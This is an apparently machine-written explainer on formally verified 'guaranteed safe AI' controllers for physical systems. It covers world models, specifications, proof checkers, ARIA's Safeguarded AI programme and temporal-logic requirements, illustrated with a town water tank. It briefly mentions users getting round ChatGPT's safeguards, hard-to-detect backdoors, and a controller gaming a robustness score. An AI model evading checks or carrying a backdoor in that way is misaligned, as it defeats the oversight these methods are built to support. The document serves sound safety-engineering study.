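# Formal specifications for safeguarded AI controllers of physical systems: writing, checking, revising and approving them

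## What a safeguarded AI controller is, and what has to be specified

In a cyber-physical system, software reads sensors and acts on physical equipment. Examples include power grids, water networks, insulin pumps and cars with automatic braking. The controller is the part of the software that chooses the actions. It works in a feedback loop: sensors measure the equipment, the controller picks an action based on the measurements, the action changes the equipment's state, and the sensors measure again. A thermostat does this with a single rule. For harder jobs, engineers can train a neural network to choose the actions, adjusting thousands or millions of numbers until the network performs well in simulation or on past data.

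A safeguarded AI controller is a trained controller deployed only with mathematical evidence that it keeps the equipment within written limits. It operates with runtime checks and a simpler backup controller. Before anyone can produce the mathematical evidence, someone has to write down how the equipment and its surroundings can behave, and which behaviour is acceptable.

Take a water tank that supplies a small town. Its level at the start of a time step is x. During the step the pump adds an amount u, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the town draws a demand d, anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The next level is therefore

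x + u − d

The controller has to set u before anyone knows d. The operator wants the level to stay between 1 and 9, because the outlet pipe sucks in air if the level is lower and the tank spills if it is higher.

### Where testing runs out

Suppose the controller ignores its sensor and always pumps 0.4, the average demand. The tank starts at 5 and demand varies at random, with every value in its range equally likely and each step independent of the last. In runs of 100 steps, the level leaves its limits roughly once in a thousand runs, so a hundred test runs will very probably all pass. But if a hot spell holds demand at 0.6, the level falls from 5 by 0.2 a step and drops below 1 on the 21st step. The tests missed this failure because they never produced a long run of high values, even though demand stayed within its known range.

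An engineer would spot this flaw by reading the controller, which is one line long. A neural network has no such line to read because its behaviour depends on all its parameters together, so testers can only try some inputs and check the outputs.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* against relying on tests, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that testers would find cryptographically hard to detect. These concerns are mostly about chatbots rather than physical equipment such as pumps. But a controller in a feedback loop adds another difficulty. Its actions determine which states it meets next, so a small error can carry the equipment into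 states that no test covered.

Tests can yield numbers, too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. More importantly, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, the figure holds only while conditions stay the same. If other drivers grow used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer apply.

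Engineers can learn more from tests by adding some theory. If each of two redundant sensors fails at most once in n uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. This bound no longer holds if something like fog or a shared power supply can make both sensors fail at once. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Better steel and regular inspection presumably contributed too, but the comparison shows what reliability an industry can come to expect once it can calculate loads instead of learning from collapses.

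In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the founding document of his research programme, Dalrymple called for a guarantee covering an infinite family of plausible starting conditions instead of a finite list of test questions. He conceded that most people considered this standard impossible or impracticable.

### World model, specification and verifier

The approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. For the tank, the world model is the equation above together with the ranges for u and d. The ranges don't come with probabilities, and economists and philosophers call this kind of uncertainty Knightian. Uncertainty is Bayesian when each value has a probability, and a good world model can represent both kinds.

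The second part is the specification, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. In this example, the level must stay between 1 and 9 at every step. Engineers usually write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. The third part is the verifier, which shows that the controller meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

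The first part, the model of the world, is needed to prove claims about the physical system. Some properties of a neural network can be stated without one, for instance that a tiny change in the input never causes a large change in the output. "When the sensor reads below 2, pump at least 0.6" also describes only the controller. But "the tank never runs dry" is a claim about the water, and proving it requires an equation that connects pumping to the water level. For this reason, Dalrymple held that properties of inputs and outputs alone cannot express any physical kind of safety.

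A verifier can check a simple controller in a few lines. Suppose the controller pumps 0.6 when the level is below 5 and 0.2 otherwise, and the town's demand stays between 0.2 and 0.6. If the level is at least 1 but below 5, it either stays the same or rises by at most 0.4. If it is 5 or above, it either stays the same or falls by at most 0.4. A tank that starts between 1 and 9 therefore always stays between 1 and 9. This argument covers infinitely many levels and every possible sequence of demands within the town's range, including the hot spell, with no need to simulate any of them.

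A neural controller seldom allows so short an argument, and finding a proof can be very hard. The approach depends on proof certificates, mathematical objects that may take enormous effort to find but that a small program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of such a checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can then let a powerful, untrusted AI system search for the proof, because a wrong proof will fail the check. They still need to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, and no proof checker can show that the last two are correct.

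Some verifiers give less than a proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1. The middle levels are automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every input if they could run for ever. At level 8, the user knows how much of the space a search has left uncovered when it stops. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero in the case of a full proof, and level 10 also requires that people can read the proof themselves. They want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees. They also rank specifications, from none at all to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. The tank's requirement belongs at level 3 of 7, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. That level is modest, but control engineers routinely write such specifications, whereas nobody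 knows how to write "never give harmful advice" as a formal specification for a chatbot.

Two further conditions complete the definition. First, the world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification, and where it cannot be exact, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few. If the town's demand in practice stays between 0.25 and 0.55, the model's wider range is safe to use and only leaves somewhat less freedom in how to run the pump. The second condition, a political one, is that the specification should encode levels of risk that society has accepted, ideally through collective deliberation. A verifier can establish that a tank runs dry less than once in a century, but people have to decide whether that is good enough for a hospital downstream.

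Together the three parts form a gatekeeper, which lets an AI controller act only where a proof or a proven bound supports its safety. In Dalrymple's plan, advanced AI models would do much of the work. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification, which teams of humans would then audit. Others would search for certificates, and a third group would be trained further to become controllers that are easier to verify.

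### A guarantee relative to a model

The proof for the tank assumed that demand never exceeds 0.6. Suppose the level is 1.5 and firefighters draw 1.2 in a single step. The controller pumps 0.6 and the level ends at 0.9, below the limit. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to the model, and the town's demand in that step was higher than the model allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how to carry such doubts into the guarantee. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a controller proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

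(1 − ε)ⁿ

Even a small ε can greatly reduce the probability that a proof supports over a long period. If a step of the tank lasts an hour and ε is one in 10,000, a proof covering a year of 8,760 steps supports a probability of only about 42%. If ε is one in a million, the figure is 99%. These are lower bounds, since a wrong model need not lead to an accident and many unusual hours would not harm the tank. Still, past a certain point a better proof adds almost nothing, and the effort is better spent on improving the model.

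One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is limited. They add that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. Both replies seem right, but their third is weaker. They argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But its model might exist only inside a neural network, and a gatekeeper needs one that people can read and audit. The objection has less force for pumps and power lines, which engineers have modelled for generations. Where human behaviour makes it a more serious problem, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible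 behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each, as the tank example does with demand.

They also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is failing. A trustworthy backup must then take over and bring the equipment to a safe state, because switching the AI off is not always enough (a car at speed still needs steering). Operators can also approve a controller for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over control. A shorter period makes the proof easier and leaves less time for the model to fail.

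### The ARIA programme

The largest effort described here to turn these ideas into working tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British agency where Dalrymple worked. He published its first plan in February 2024 and revised it later that year. The plan had three technical areas, each meant to answer a particular kind of sceptic. "Scaffolding" was to build languages and software for models, specifications and proofs, in answer to those who say that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. "Machine learning" was to produce, in simulation, a trained controller for a significant system that had proven safety bounds and outperformed uncertified rivals. "Applications" was to get one organisation to run such a system in production. Candidate uses included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.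 The plan's economic argument was that safeguarded systems could earn enough for the world to agree to use powerful AI only in this form.

Work on the first and third areas went ahead. Mathematicians and computer scientists began defining the languages, including certificates which show that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification" (ARIA, *Funded projects*). The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams across the UK had funding for applications in April 2025. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of their work.

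The machine-learning area never got past its preliminary phase. ARIA set aside £18 million for one non-profit institution to do the work, then cancelled the competition. In an interview of 28 November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would arrive without a dedicated team. He had already thought he would probably choose no winner. He probably made the decision some weeks before the interview, because he recalled that applications were close to closing, and the ARIA (2025) call for proposals gave a deadline of 1 October.

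ARIA next changed the programme's applications area. It dropped a planned second round for cyber-physical systems, let the existing projects run to their scheduled end, and turned to cybersecurity. It did so because, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems whose actions it checks. In spring 2026 Dalrymple became technical adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director, a change that ARIA (2026) reported on 30 April.

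Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May. It moved the £18 million into the toolkit and reduced the programme to two areas, tooling and applications. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Control of physical systems remains a later goal "as the underlying tooling and capabilities mature". Ammann defines it broadly, to include planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees as well as closed loops made of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup.

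ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects on 20 May 2026. Under the call (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, 2026), three to six teams would build software with machine-checked proofs, and one independent team would attack the results every eight weeks. The call included an attacking team because a specification may be incomplete or may rest on assumptions that fail in use, as in the tank example. ARIA has since announced eight funded cybersecurity projects, and its *Safeguarded AI* funding page invites further proposals on a rolling basis.

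The programme ends in December 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then. None of the reasons for the change is evidence that safeguarded controllers do not work. But the dedicated contest between certified and uncertified controllers did not happen, so evidence for safeguarded controllers has to come from work done elsewhere and from whatever the remaining application teams produce.

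### From model to approval

Putting a neural network in charge of the tank starts with the model. Somebody has to find out where the figures 0.2 and 0.6 came from, and whether to allow for leaks, a faulty level sensor or a pump that responds late. Next comes the specification, which must state whether the level has to stay between 1 and 9 always, or with a given probability over a given number of years. The operator should then check that the formal statement matches what the town needs, because a controller that holds the level at 1.1 all summer meets the limits but leaves almost no water for fighting a fire.

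Only then is it worth proving that the network meets the specification for every level and every demand the model allows. Once the pump is running, a shield can enforce the limits by replacing dangerous actions before they reach the equipment, with a backup controller behind it. A few years later, a new housing estate raises peak demand to 0.7. The old certificate no longer covers the town, and the engineers must work out how much of it they can keep. A person with the authority to refuse must read the evidence and decide whether to approve the controller before it operates a real valve, and again after every such change.

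## Modelling the physical system and its uncertainty

The tank's model fits on one line because it leaves out almost everything, including water pressure, temperature and the pipes under the streets. These don't matter while the specification concerns only the water level. If the operator also wanted enough pressure on the top floor of the hospital, the model would have to include pressure. Choosing a model therefore starts with the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want a model detailed enough to express the specification, and note that a coarser one can make proofs easier but may predict less accurately.

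### Four kinds of model

Differential equations give the rate at which each quantity changes. For the tank, the level would change continuously, at a rate of inflow minus outflow, instead of jumping once a step. An engineer can often prove properties of such a model without solving the equations. For example, if inflow is at least as large as outflow whenever the level is at 1 or lower, a level that starts above 1 can never fall below it, whatever the flows are at higher levels. Differential equations suit quantities that vary smoothly, such as the frequency of a power grid or the glucose in a patient's blood.

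Most equipment also switches between modes. The tank's pump, for example, might be off, starting or running. A hybrid automaton models this with a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equations, and rules for jumping from one mode to another. The usual aim is to prove that the system can never reach a bad combination of mode and level. No algorithm can decide this for every hybrid automaton, so tools usually compute a larger set that contains every reachable state and check that it contains no bad ones. Automatic braking in a car is a typical application of hybrid automata.

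A Markov decision process lists states and actions, and gives a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities may depend only on the present state and the action, so anything from the past that matters, such as how long a pump has been running, has to be part of the state. If the list is finite and not too long, a program can compute the highest probability of ever reaching a bad state, over all ways of choosing actions. Such models suit machines that fail at random and need repair, or a warehouse with random orders. The main difficulty is the number of states. If a model divides each tank's level into 8 bands, a network of 20 tanks has 8²⁰ combinations, about a billion billion.

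Petri nets describe activities that run in parallel and compete for resources. A net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. Suppose two pumps share a power supply that can run only one at a time. A single token represents the free supply. Starting either pump takes the token, and stopping the pump puts it back. The number of free supplies plus running pumps is therefore always 1, so the two pumps never run together. We can prove this without any data about the water. Petri nets also suit supply chains and hospital workflows.

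### Where the numbers come from

Suppose the operator took the upper limit of 0.6 from the highest hourly demand in last year's records. If this year is like last year, there is an even chance that its peak will be higher, because the highest hour of the two years is equally likely to fall in either. The capacity of the town's outlet main is a firmer limit, since the town cannot draw more than the main can carry, but it is also higher, at least the 1.2 that the firefighters drew.

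Omitting a small effect from the model can matter as much as setting a wrong limit. A leak of 0.05 a step would invalidate the earlier proof for the controller that pumps 0.6 when the level is below 5 and 0.2 otherwise. With demand at 0.6, the level would fall by 0.05 a step, and a tank that started just under 5 would drop below 1 within 80 steps. Once someone has thought of the leak, the repair is easy. The engineer subtracts a leak term of between 0 and 0.05 from the level at each step of the model, and changes the controller to pump 0.65 when the level is below 5.

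### Known probabilities and known bounds

The model allows any demand from 0.2 to 0.6 and gives no probabilities. An engineer can leave it that way or fit a distribution to the records, and the two choices support different guarantees.

For the controller that always pumps 0.4, the bounds guarantee only 20 steps, which is how long the tank can last in a hot spell. If every demand in the range is equally likely and each step is independent of the previous one, the claim covers 100 steps, but only with about 99.9% probability.

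That figure depends heavily on the assumption that demand at each step is independent of demand at earlier steps. If demand instead held one value for ten steps and then jumped to another, with every value still equally likely, each value would occur as often as before over a long period. But the level would leave its limits in about 40% of runs of 100 steps, roughly 400 times as often. The bounded model needs no correction, because it already allowed every sequence of demands.

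For the controller that switches between 0.6 and 0.2, the bounds are enough to prove that the tank is safe. A distribution would still help the operator estimate how often the tank will be nearly empty or how often the pump will switch, because these frequencies can't be worked out from the bounds.

Many problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose demand is drawn uniformly and independently at each step from a band 0.36 wide, and the engineer knows only that the band's centre is between 0.38 and 0.42. Each possible centre gives a different distribution, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them. In the worst case, the controller that always pumps 0.4 has about a 3% chance of leaving the limits within 100 steps. If the centre were known to be 0.40, the chance would be about 0.02%. ARIA's 2024 call for theory proposals recommends such sets of distributions, called credal sets, as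 a baseline for combining the two kinds of uncertainty.

Dalrymple objected to replacing bounds with a probability for everything, because some sets of possibilities come with no probabilities, nor even an obvious way to treat them all as equally likely. For example, nobody has meaningful frequencies for the ways a future operator might override the pump. ARIA also wanted models that can leave some cases unspecified. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Clarification questions* explains that the probabilities in such a model may add up to less than 1. A cautious verifier can count the missing probability as probability of failure.

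### Over-approximation and its price

A model soundly over-approximates a system if it allows everything the system can do, and possibly more. A proof that something never happens, or is always true, in the model therefore also holds for the system. This does not work for proofs that something can happen, because a model of a tank, for example, may allow a level of 8 that the real tank never reaches.

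Engineers often over-approximate to make checking easier. For example, they can divide the tank's levels into eight bands, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on up to 9. Under the controller that switches at 5, a level in one of the four lower bands stays in its band or moves up one, and a level in one of the four upper bands stays or moves down one. A program can check eight bands instantly and confirm that no move leads out of the tank.

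But the bands also lose information. In the real tank, a level below 2 is still below 4 three steps later, because it rises by at most 0.4 a step. In the band model, the level can climb a whole band each step and reach the band from 4 to 5, so the verifier cannot confirm that it stays below 4. Narrower bands remove this false alarm but take more computing.

Caution about demand can do far more harm. Raising the upper limit on demand to 1.2 to cover fires would keep the model sound but make it useless, because in the worst case the tank would lose 0.2 a step even with the pump at full power. No controller could then guarantee to keep even a full tank within its limits for more than 40 steps.

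The engineer can do better by adding knowledge about fires to the model. Suppose the fire brigade confirms that a fire lasts at most three steps and that at least three ordinary steps always follow. The model now has two modes, ordinary and fire, and a controller works if it pumps 1 when the level is below 2, 0.6 when the level is at least 2 but below 5, and 0.2 when the level is 5 or more. Ordinary demand never takes the level from 2 or more to below 2. The worst case is a fire that starts when the level is exactly 2. The controller pumps only 0.6 in the first step, so the level falls to 1.4, then to 1.2 and 1.0. Three ordinary steps at full pumping bring it back to at least 2.2. A tank that starts between 2 and 9 therefore stays between 1 and 9, even when there are fires. The operator has to keep one unit of water in reserve, and the guarantee now also depends on the fire brigade being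 right.

### Joining models together

A power grid has a frequency that varies smoothly, breakers that trip, random weather and repair crews with a queue of jobs, so no single kind of model suits all of it. ARIA's call lists several ways of joining models. A system can switch between models, as the tank did between ordinary demand and fire. Two models can run side by side and match on whatever they share, such as the flow in a pipe between two districts. One model's behaviour can also set another's parameters, as in Dalrymple's example of an epidemic in which a lockdown changes demand on the power grid.

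Planning for the worst case requires more spare capacity as the number of parts grows. Twenty towns that each draw between 0.2 and 0.6 may together draw anything from 4 to 12. If their demands were independent and evenly spread over that range, the total would exceed 9.6 only about once in a thousand steps, and a network built for 12 would look wasteful. But a heatwave raises demand in all the towns at once, so the total may come close to 12.

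Proofs about the parts must also be joined, since nobody can check a billion billion combinations one at a time. A common method is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove something about each part, assuming that its neighbours behave as promised. For example, engineers at the waterworks upstream prove that their plant meets every request of up to 1 a step. The tank's engineers prove that their controller never requests more, provided that the plant has met all earlier requests. Each request depends only on earlier deliveries, so the two proofs support each other step by step without circular reasoning.

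ARIA's theory teams hope to do all this in one mathematical framework. Ammann argues that building the tools around any single modelling language would limit their uses too early, so the teams are looking for a framework in which people can express and combine existing languages. They are building it on category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the relations between them, in which Petri nets, hybrid automata and electronic circuits are all diagrams of the same general kind. The framework should also let engineers prove how two models are related, for instance that one soundly over-approximates the other or stays within a stated distance of it. ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) compares the intended framework to relational algebra, which transformed databases after 1970.

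The drawback of such a general language is that no algorithm can decide every question expressible in it. ARIA accepts that an AI system searching for proofs will sometimes fail to prove a true claim.

The agency's programme page lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages. In May 2026 Ammann was still aiming to deliver it. Theory on composing systems has continued to appear. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) uses operads, which describe how parts fit together into a whole. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead an ARIA theory project. It applies assume-guarantee reasoning to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down after a disturbance. If such functions can be built from parts, engineers could prove that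 a large network is stable without analysing it all at once. This work is still mathematics and some way from a tool that a water engineer could use.

### Comparing the model with measurements

Conformance testing compares a model's behaviour with that of the real equipment. For a bounded model, the engineer checks whether it allows every recorded step. Suppose the log shows a level of 4.30, pumping of 0.60 and a next level of 4.15. Demand must have been 0.75, which the model does not allow, so this record alone refutes the model. But if each sensor reading can be off by 0.1, demand may have been anything from 0.55 to 0.95, so the engineer cannot tell from this record whether the model is wrong.

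An engineer can rarely refute a probabilistic model with a single record, and so has to compare predicted and observed frequencies over many steps. One important test is whether high demands tend to follow one another, because spells of high demand made the 99.9% figure so misleading.

Some models predict one exact course instead of a range. For these, engineers feed the same inputs to the model and the equipment and measure how much the results differ. If the tank's real level always stays within 0.1 of the predicted level, a proof that the predicted level stays between 1.1 and 8.9 also shows that the real level stays between 1 and 9. But the tests may miss larger differences, because they cover only the conditions that somebody tried.

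Records alone give limited assurance. If a year of hourly data contains no violation of the model, and the hours are independent, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that violations occur less than once in about 2,900 hours. Showing that they occur less than once in a million hours would take about 340 years of violation-free records. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from physical knowledge, such as the conservation of water, and from equipment that limits what can happen. Tests are most informative under extreme conditions, such as several hydrants open on a hot day.

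Sometimes a fitted model works well without any such backing. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a post defending the approach, Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but adding three simulated springs worked well enough. A proof about the robot would need a certified bound on the error of those springs, and Ammann notes that nobody has certified one.

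### Language models as modellers

Writing formal models takes a great deal of expert labour, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models do much of it. The language models would write probabilistic programs, which describe a system partly through random draws, and human experts would check the programs. Dalrymple and colleagues think the main challenge is making the programs predict accurately.

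How far to trust a world model depends on how it is checked. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0, where there is no model, to 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and needs no model. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. Level 2 is a learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the models fully, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the models soundly abstract from the laws of physics. A model drafted by a language model could reach any level from 2 to 4.

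Dalrymple's plan for the ARIA programme included training AI models to read physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, to extract mathematical models from scientific papers, and to propose new ones from data alone. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area that included this work, so the programme lost its main chance to measure how often the parameters and models that AI drafts are wrong.

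The remaining evidence is indirect. Ammann pointed to WorldCoder, an AI agent that learns about its surroundings by writing a program to predict them, and to rising scores on mathematics benchmarks. More recently, Ammann cited an AI model that rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. None of these results gives an error rate for models of physical equipment, and programming skill may not predict that rate well. A rewritten toolkit can be checked against the original, but running a model of a tank won't reveal that the model leaves out a leak.

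A useful test would be to give a language model the documents for equipment whose behaviour engineers already know, and count how often its draft model of the equipment rules out something the equipment does. Drafts that allow behaviour the equipment cannot produce should be counted separately, because they make a controller more cautious or a proof impossible but do not make a guarantee false.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

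Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that the proofs would be valid, but doubt that they would matter. Ammann answers one argument about the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had formally verified that the onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof about the physical landing, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued that people who use a world model still have to show that it matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. His example was a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for people. Nobody could write the model this requires, because biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body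 does.

The tank example partly supports his view. Someone had to think of the leak and the fire, since formal methods did not discover them. But once they were in the model, the arithmetic showed, as a list of hazards would not have, that a tiny leak could empty the tank and that a reserve of one unit was enough for the worst fire.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the true value is 20 or 45. For the same reason, engineers don't need to know the starting conditions completely, though some critics suppose they do. If engineers misjudge the tank's starting level by 0.1, and the pumping and demand stay the same, the prediction is still off by 0.1 a hundred steps later. But in a system where errors double at every step, an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten steps.

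Two of the criteria for choosing applications in Dalrymple's plan reflect that difference. A suitable problem had to be "known in principle", which excludes areas where scientists lack a solid shared understanding or cannot measure what matters; the difficulty should come from the number of parts in the system. It also had to be "predictable in principle", so that small differences in starting conditions do not make the forecast useless. Water networks and power lines meet both criteria fairly easily, and the DNA proposal fails the first. Dalrymple did not apply the criteria strictly, since his list of possible applications included weather prediction, the standard example of sensitivity to starting conditions. For scientific models of weather, epidemics and economies, Ammann now suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

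Restricting the method in this way answers much of the objection but raises another. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, and about advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. He also called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful, and asked for a demonstration. His complaint about advocacy is fair. His dismissal of over-approximations goes too far for physical equipment, where Dalrymple and colleagues cite hand-written models of aircraft controllers' surroundings. That dismissal is harder to answer where people are part of the system, and another commenter asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology.

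The tank's model doesn't have to predict what the town's residents will do, because the outlet main limits how much water they can draw. Dalrymple and colleagues allow one system to combine strong models of its machinery with weaker models of the people around it, which works as long as something physical limits what those people can do. On a city street, little physically limits what pedestrians can do. If a car's model lets any pedestrian step into the road at any moment, the car can hardly move, but if the model assumes that pedestrians will stay on the pavement, the guarantee depends on their doing so.

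## Writing requirements as formal specifications

After finishing a model of the tank, an engineer still has to write down what the controller must achieve in the model. Almost everyone starts with something that could go wrong, and turning that into a formula requires settling questions that ordinary wording leaves open.

### From a hazard to a formula

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways equipment could do harm. In one common method, engineers apply five guide words to each command: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the command "pump 0.6", omission means that the pump does not start, and commission means that it runs without a command. Early and late mean that it starts a step too soon or too late, and value means that it moves the wrong amount, such as 0.2 instead of 0.6. The engineers then work out the consequences of each deviation. On a hot day, a late start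 could let the water level fall until the outlet pipe sucks in air and the hospital loses its water.

The engineers derive a requirement from this hazard in plain language: "If the tank gets low, the controller shall refill it in good time." Any operator can understand this, but a program can't check it until someone defines "low", "refill" and "in good time" with numbers. Suppose they define "low" as a level below 2, "refill" as reaching a level of at least 3, and "in good time" as within five steps.

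Next they rewrite the requirement in controlled English, a small part of the language in which every permitted sentence has exactly one meaning. NASA's free Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts sentences such as this one, where a tick is one time step:

Whenever level < 2 the Controller shall within 5 ticks satisfy level >= 3

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe the grammar. A sentence must name a component, contain the word "shall" and state a response. It may also give a mode of operation, a condition, a probability and a timing, such as "immediately", "always", "before" or "within". FRET stores a formula pattern for each of 560 combinations of these choices and fills in the engineer's variables. For the sentence above, the formula amounts to

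G (x < 2 → F[0,5] x ≥ 3)

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,5] means "at some point between now and five steps from now". The limits on the level are simpler:

G (1 ≤ x ≤ 9)

The controller that pumps 0.6 when the level is below 5 and 0.2 otherwise keeps the tank within its limits but can miss the deadline. If demand stays at 0.6, a level of 1.5 never changes. Pumping 1 whenever the level is below 3 meets the deadline, because the level then rises by at least 0.4 a step and gets from 1 to 3 within five steps.

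In controlled English, changing one word can change what a requirement means. "Upon level < 2 the Controller shall immediately satisfy pump = 1" requires full pumping for one step, when the level drops below 2. If "whenever" replaces "upon", the sentence requires full pumping at every step at which the level is below 2.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, applied the whole procedure to a robot that helps people get dressed. They began with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. "Timely" became 5 ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The expert based these numbers on experience with laboratory dressing experiments.

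The number of requirements also changed as some were split and others merged, leaving 117 distinct sentences. One requirement contained three duties: pausing when a collision threatens, warning a user who moves out of range, and making an emergency stop. The duty to pause was identical to a requirement that came from a different hazard. In other projects the number grows. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller became 42 after discussions with the manufacturer and a study of 20 test cases.

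Merging requirements can lose part of what they demand. The dressing robot had to listen for the user's voice while giving spoken feedback, and it had to stop the feedback when the user spoke. Chakraborty and colleagues found that both requirements had become the same sentence, which tells the robot what to do once it has detected speech. A robot with a broken microphone would satisfy that sentence because it would never detect speech.

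### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Linear temporal logic, the oldest temporal logic in common use, works with statements that are either true or false at each step, such as "the pump is on". Besides G and F, it has the operators X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Signal temporal logic replaces the true-or-false statements with comparisons between measured quantities and numbers, and puts time limits on the operators. Both tank formulas are written in signal temporal logic.

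*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines each comparison through a function that must not be negative. For example, "the level is at least 1" becomes x − 1 ≥ 0, where x is the level. Engineers can use the values of these functions to give a whole formula a score, called its robustness. The score of a single comparison is the value of its function. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest within its time limit. The behaviour meets the formula if the score is positive and fails to meet it if the score is negative.

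For the limits on the tank, the score is therefore the smallest value that x − 1 or 9 − x takes at any step. Suppose the level goes from 4.0 to 2.5 to 1.3. The distances to the lower limit are 3.0, 1.5 and 0.3, and the distances to the upper limit are all larger, so the score is 0.3. Each level could be off by any amount less than 0.3 without changing the verdict. If the sensor is never off by more than 0.1, the real tank stayed within its limits too. Engineers can also use the score to find which of a thousand successful test runs came closest to failing, and a search program can look for failures by trying to lower it.

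The deadline also has a score. "If the level is below 2, it reaches 3 within five steps" is the same as "either the level is not below 2, or it reaches 3 within five steps". The score at each step is therefore the larger of the current level minus 2 and the highest level over the next five steps minus 3. If the level is 1.8 and climbs to 3.2 in time, the score at that step is 0.2. If it climbs only to 2.7, it misses the target by 0.3, but the score is −0.2 because the rule would not have applied had the level started 0.2 higher, at 2.0.

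Robustness can mislead because it measures only the worst moment. A tank that dips to 1.3 once and spends the rest of the year at 5 gets the same score as one that stays at 1.3 all year. The choice of units also matters. If the operator adds a pressure limit, the combined score is the smaller of a margin in metres and a margin in bar, so switching from bar to kilopascals can change which margin sets the score. And a controller trained to maximise the score will try to hold the level at exactly 5, where the score peaks at 4, whatever the electricity costs.

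A formula with no time limit, such as "The tank will eventually be full", cannot fail in any finite record, because the tank might still fill after the record ends.

### Other forms of specification

A reach-avoid requirement asks the system to arrive somewhere without passing through danger. After maintenance has left the tank at 1.5, the operator may want at least 5 within ten steps, with no shortage or spill on the way:

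(1 ≤ x ≤ 9) U[0,10] (x ≥ 5)

Full pumping achieves this within nine steps. Reach-avoid requirements suit tasks with an end, such as docking a spacecraft or parking a car, but they impose no conditions after the system reaches its target. A controller that fills the tank to 5 and then lets it run dry satisfies the formula, so the operator has to add a requirement for what must hold afterwards.

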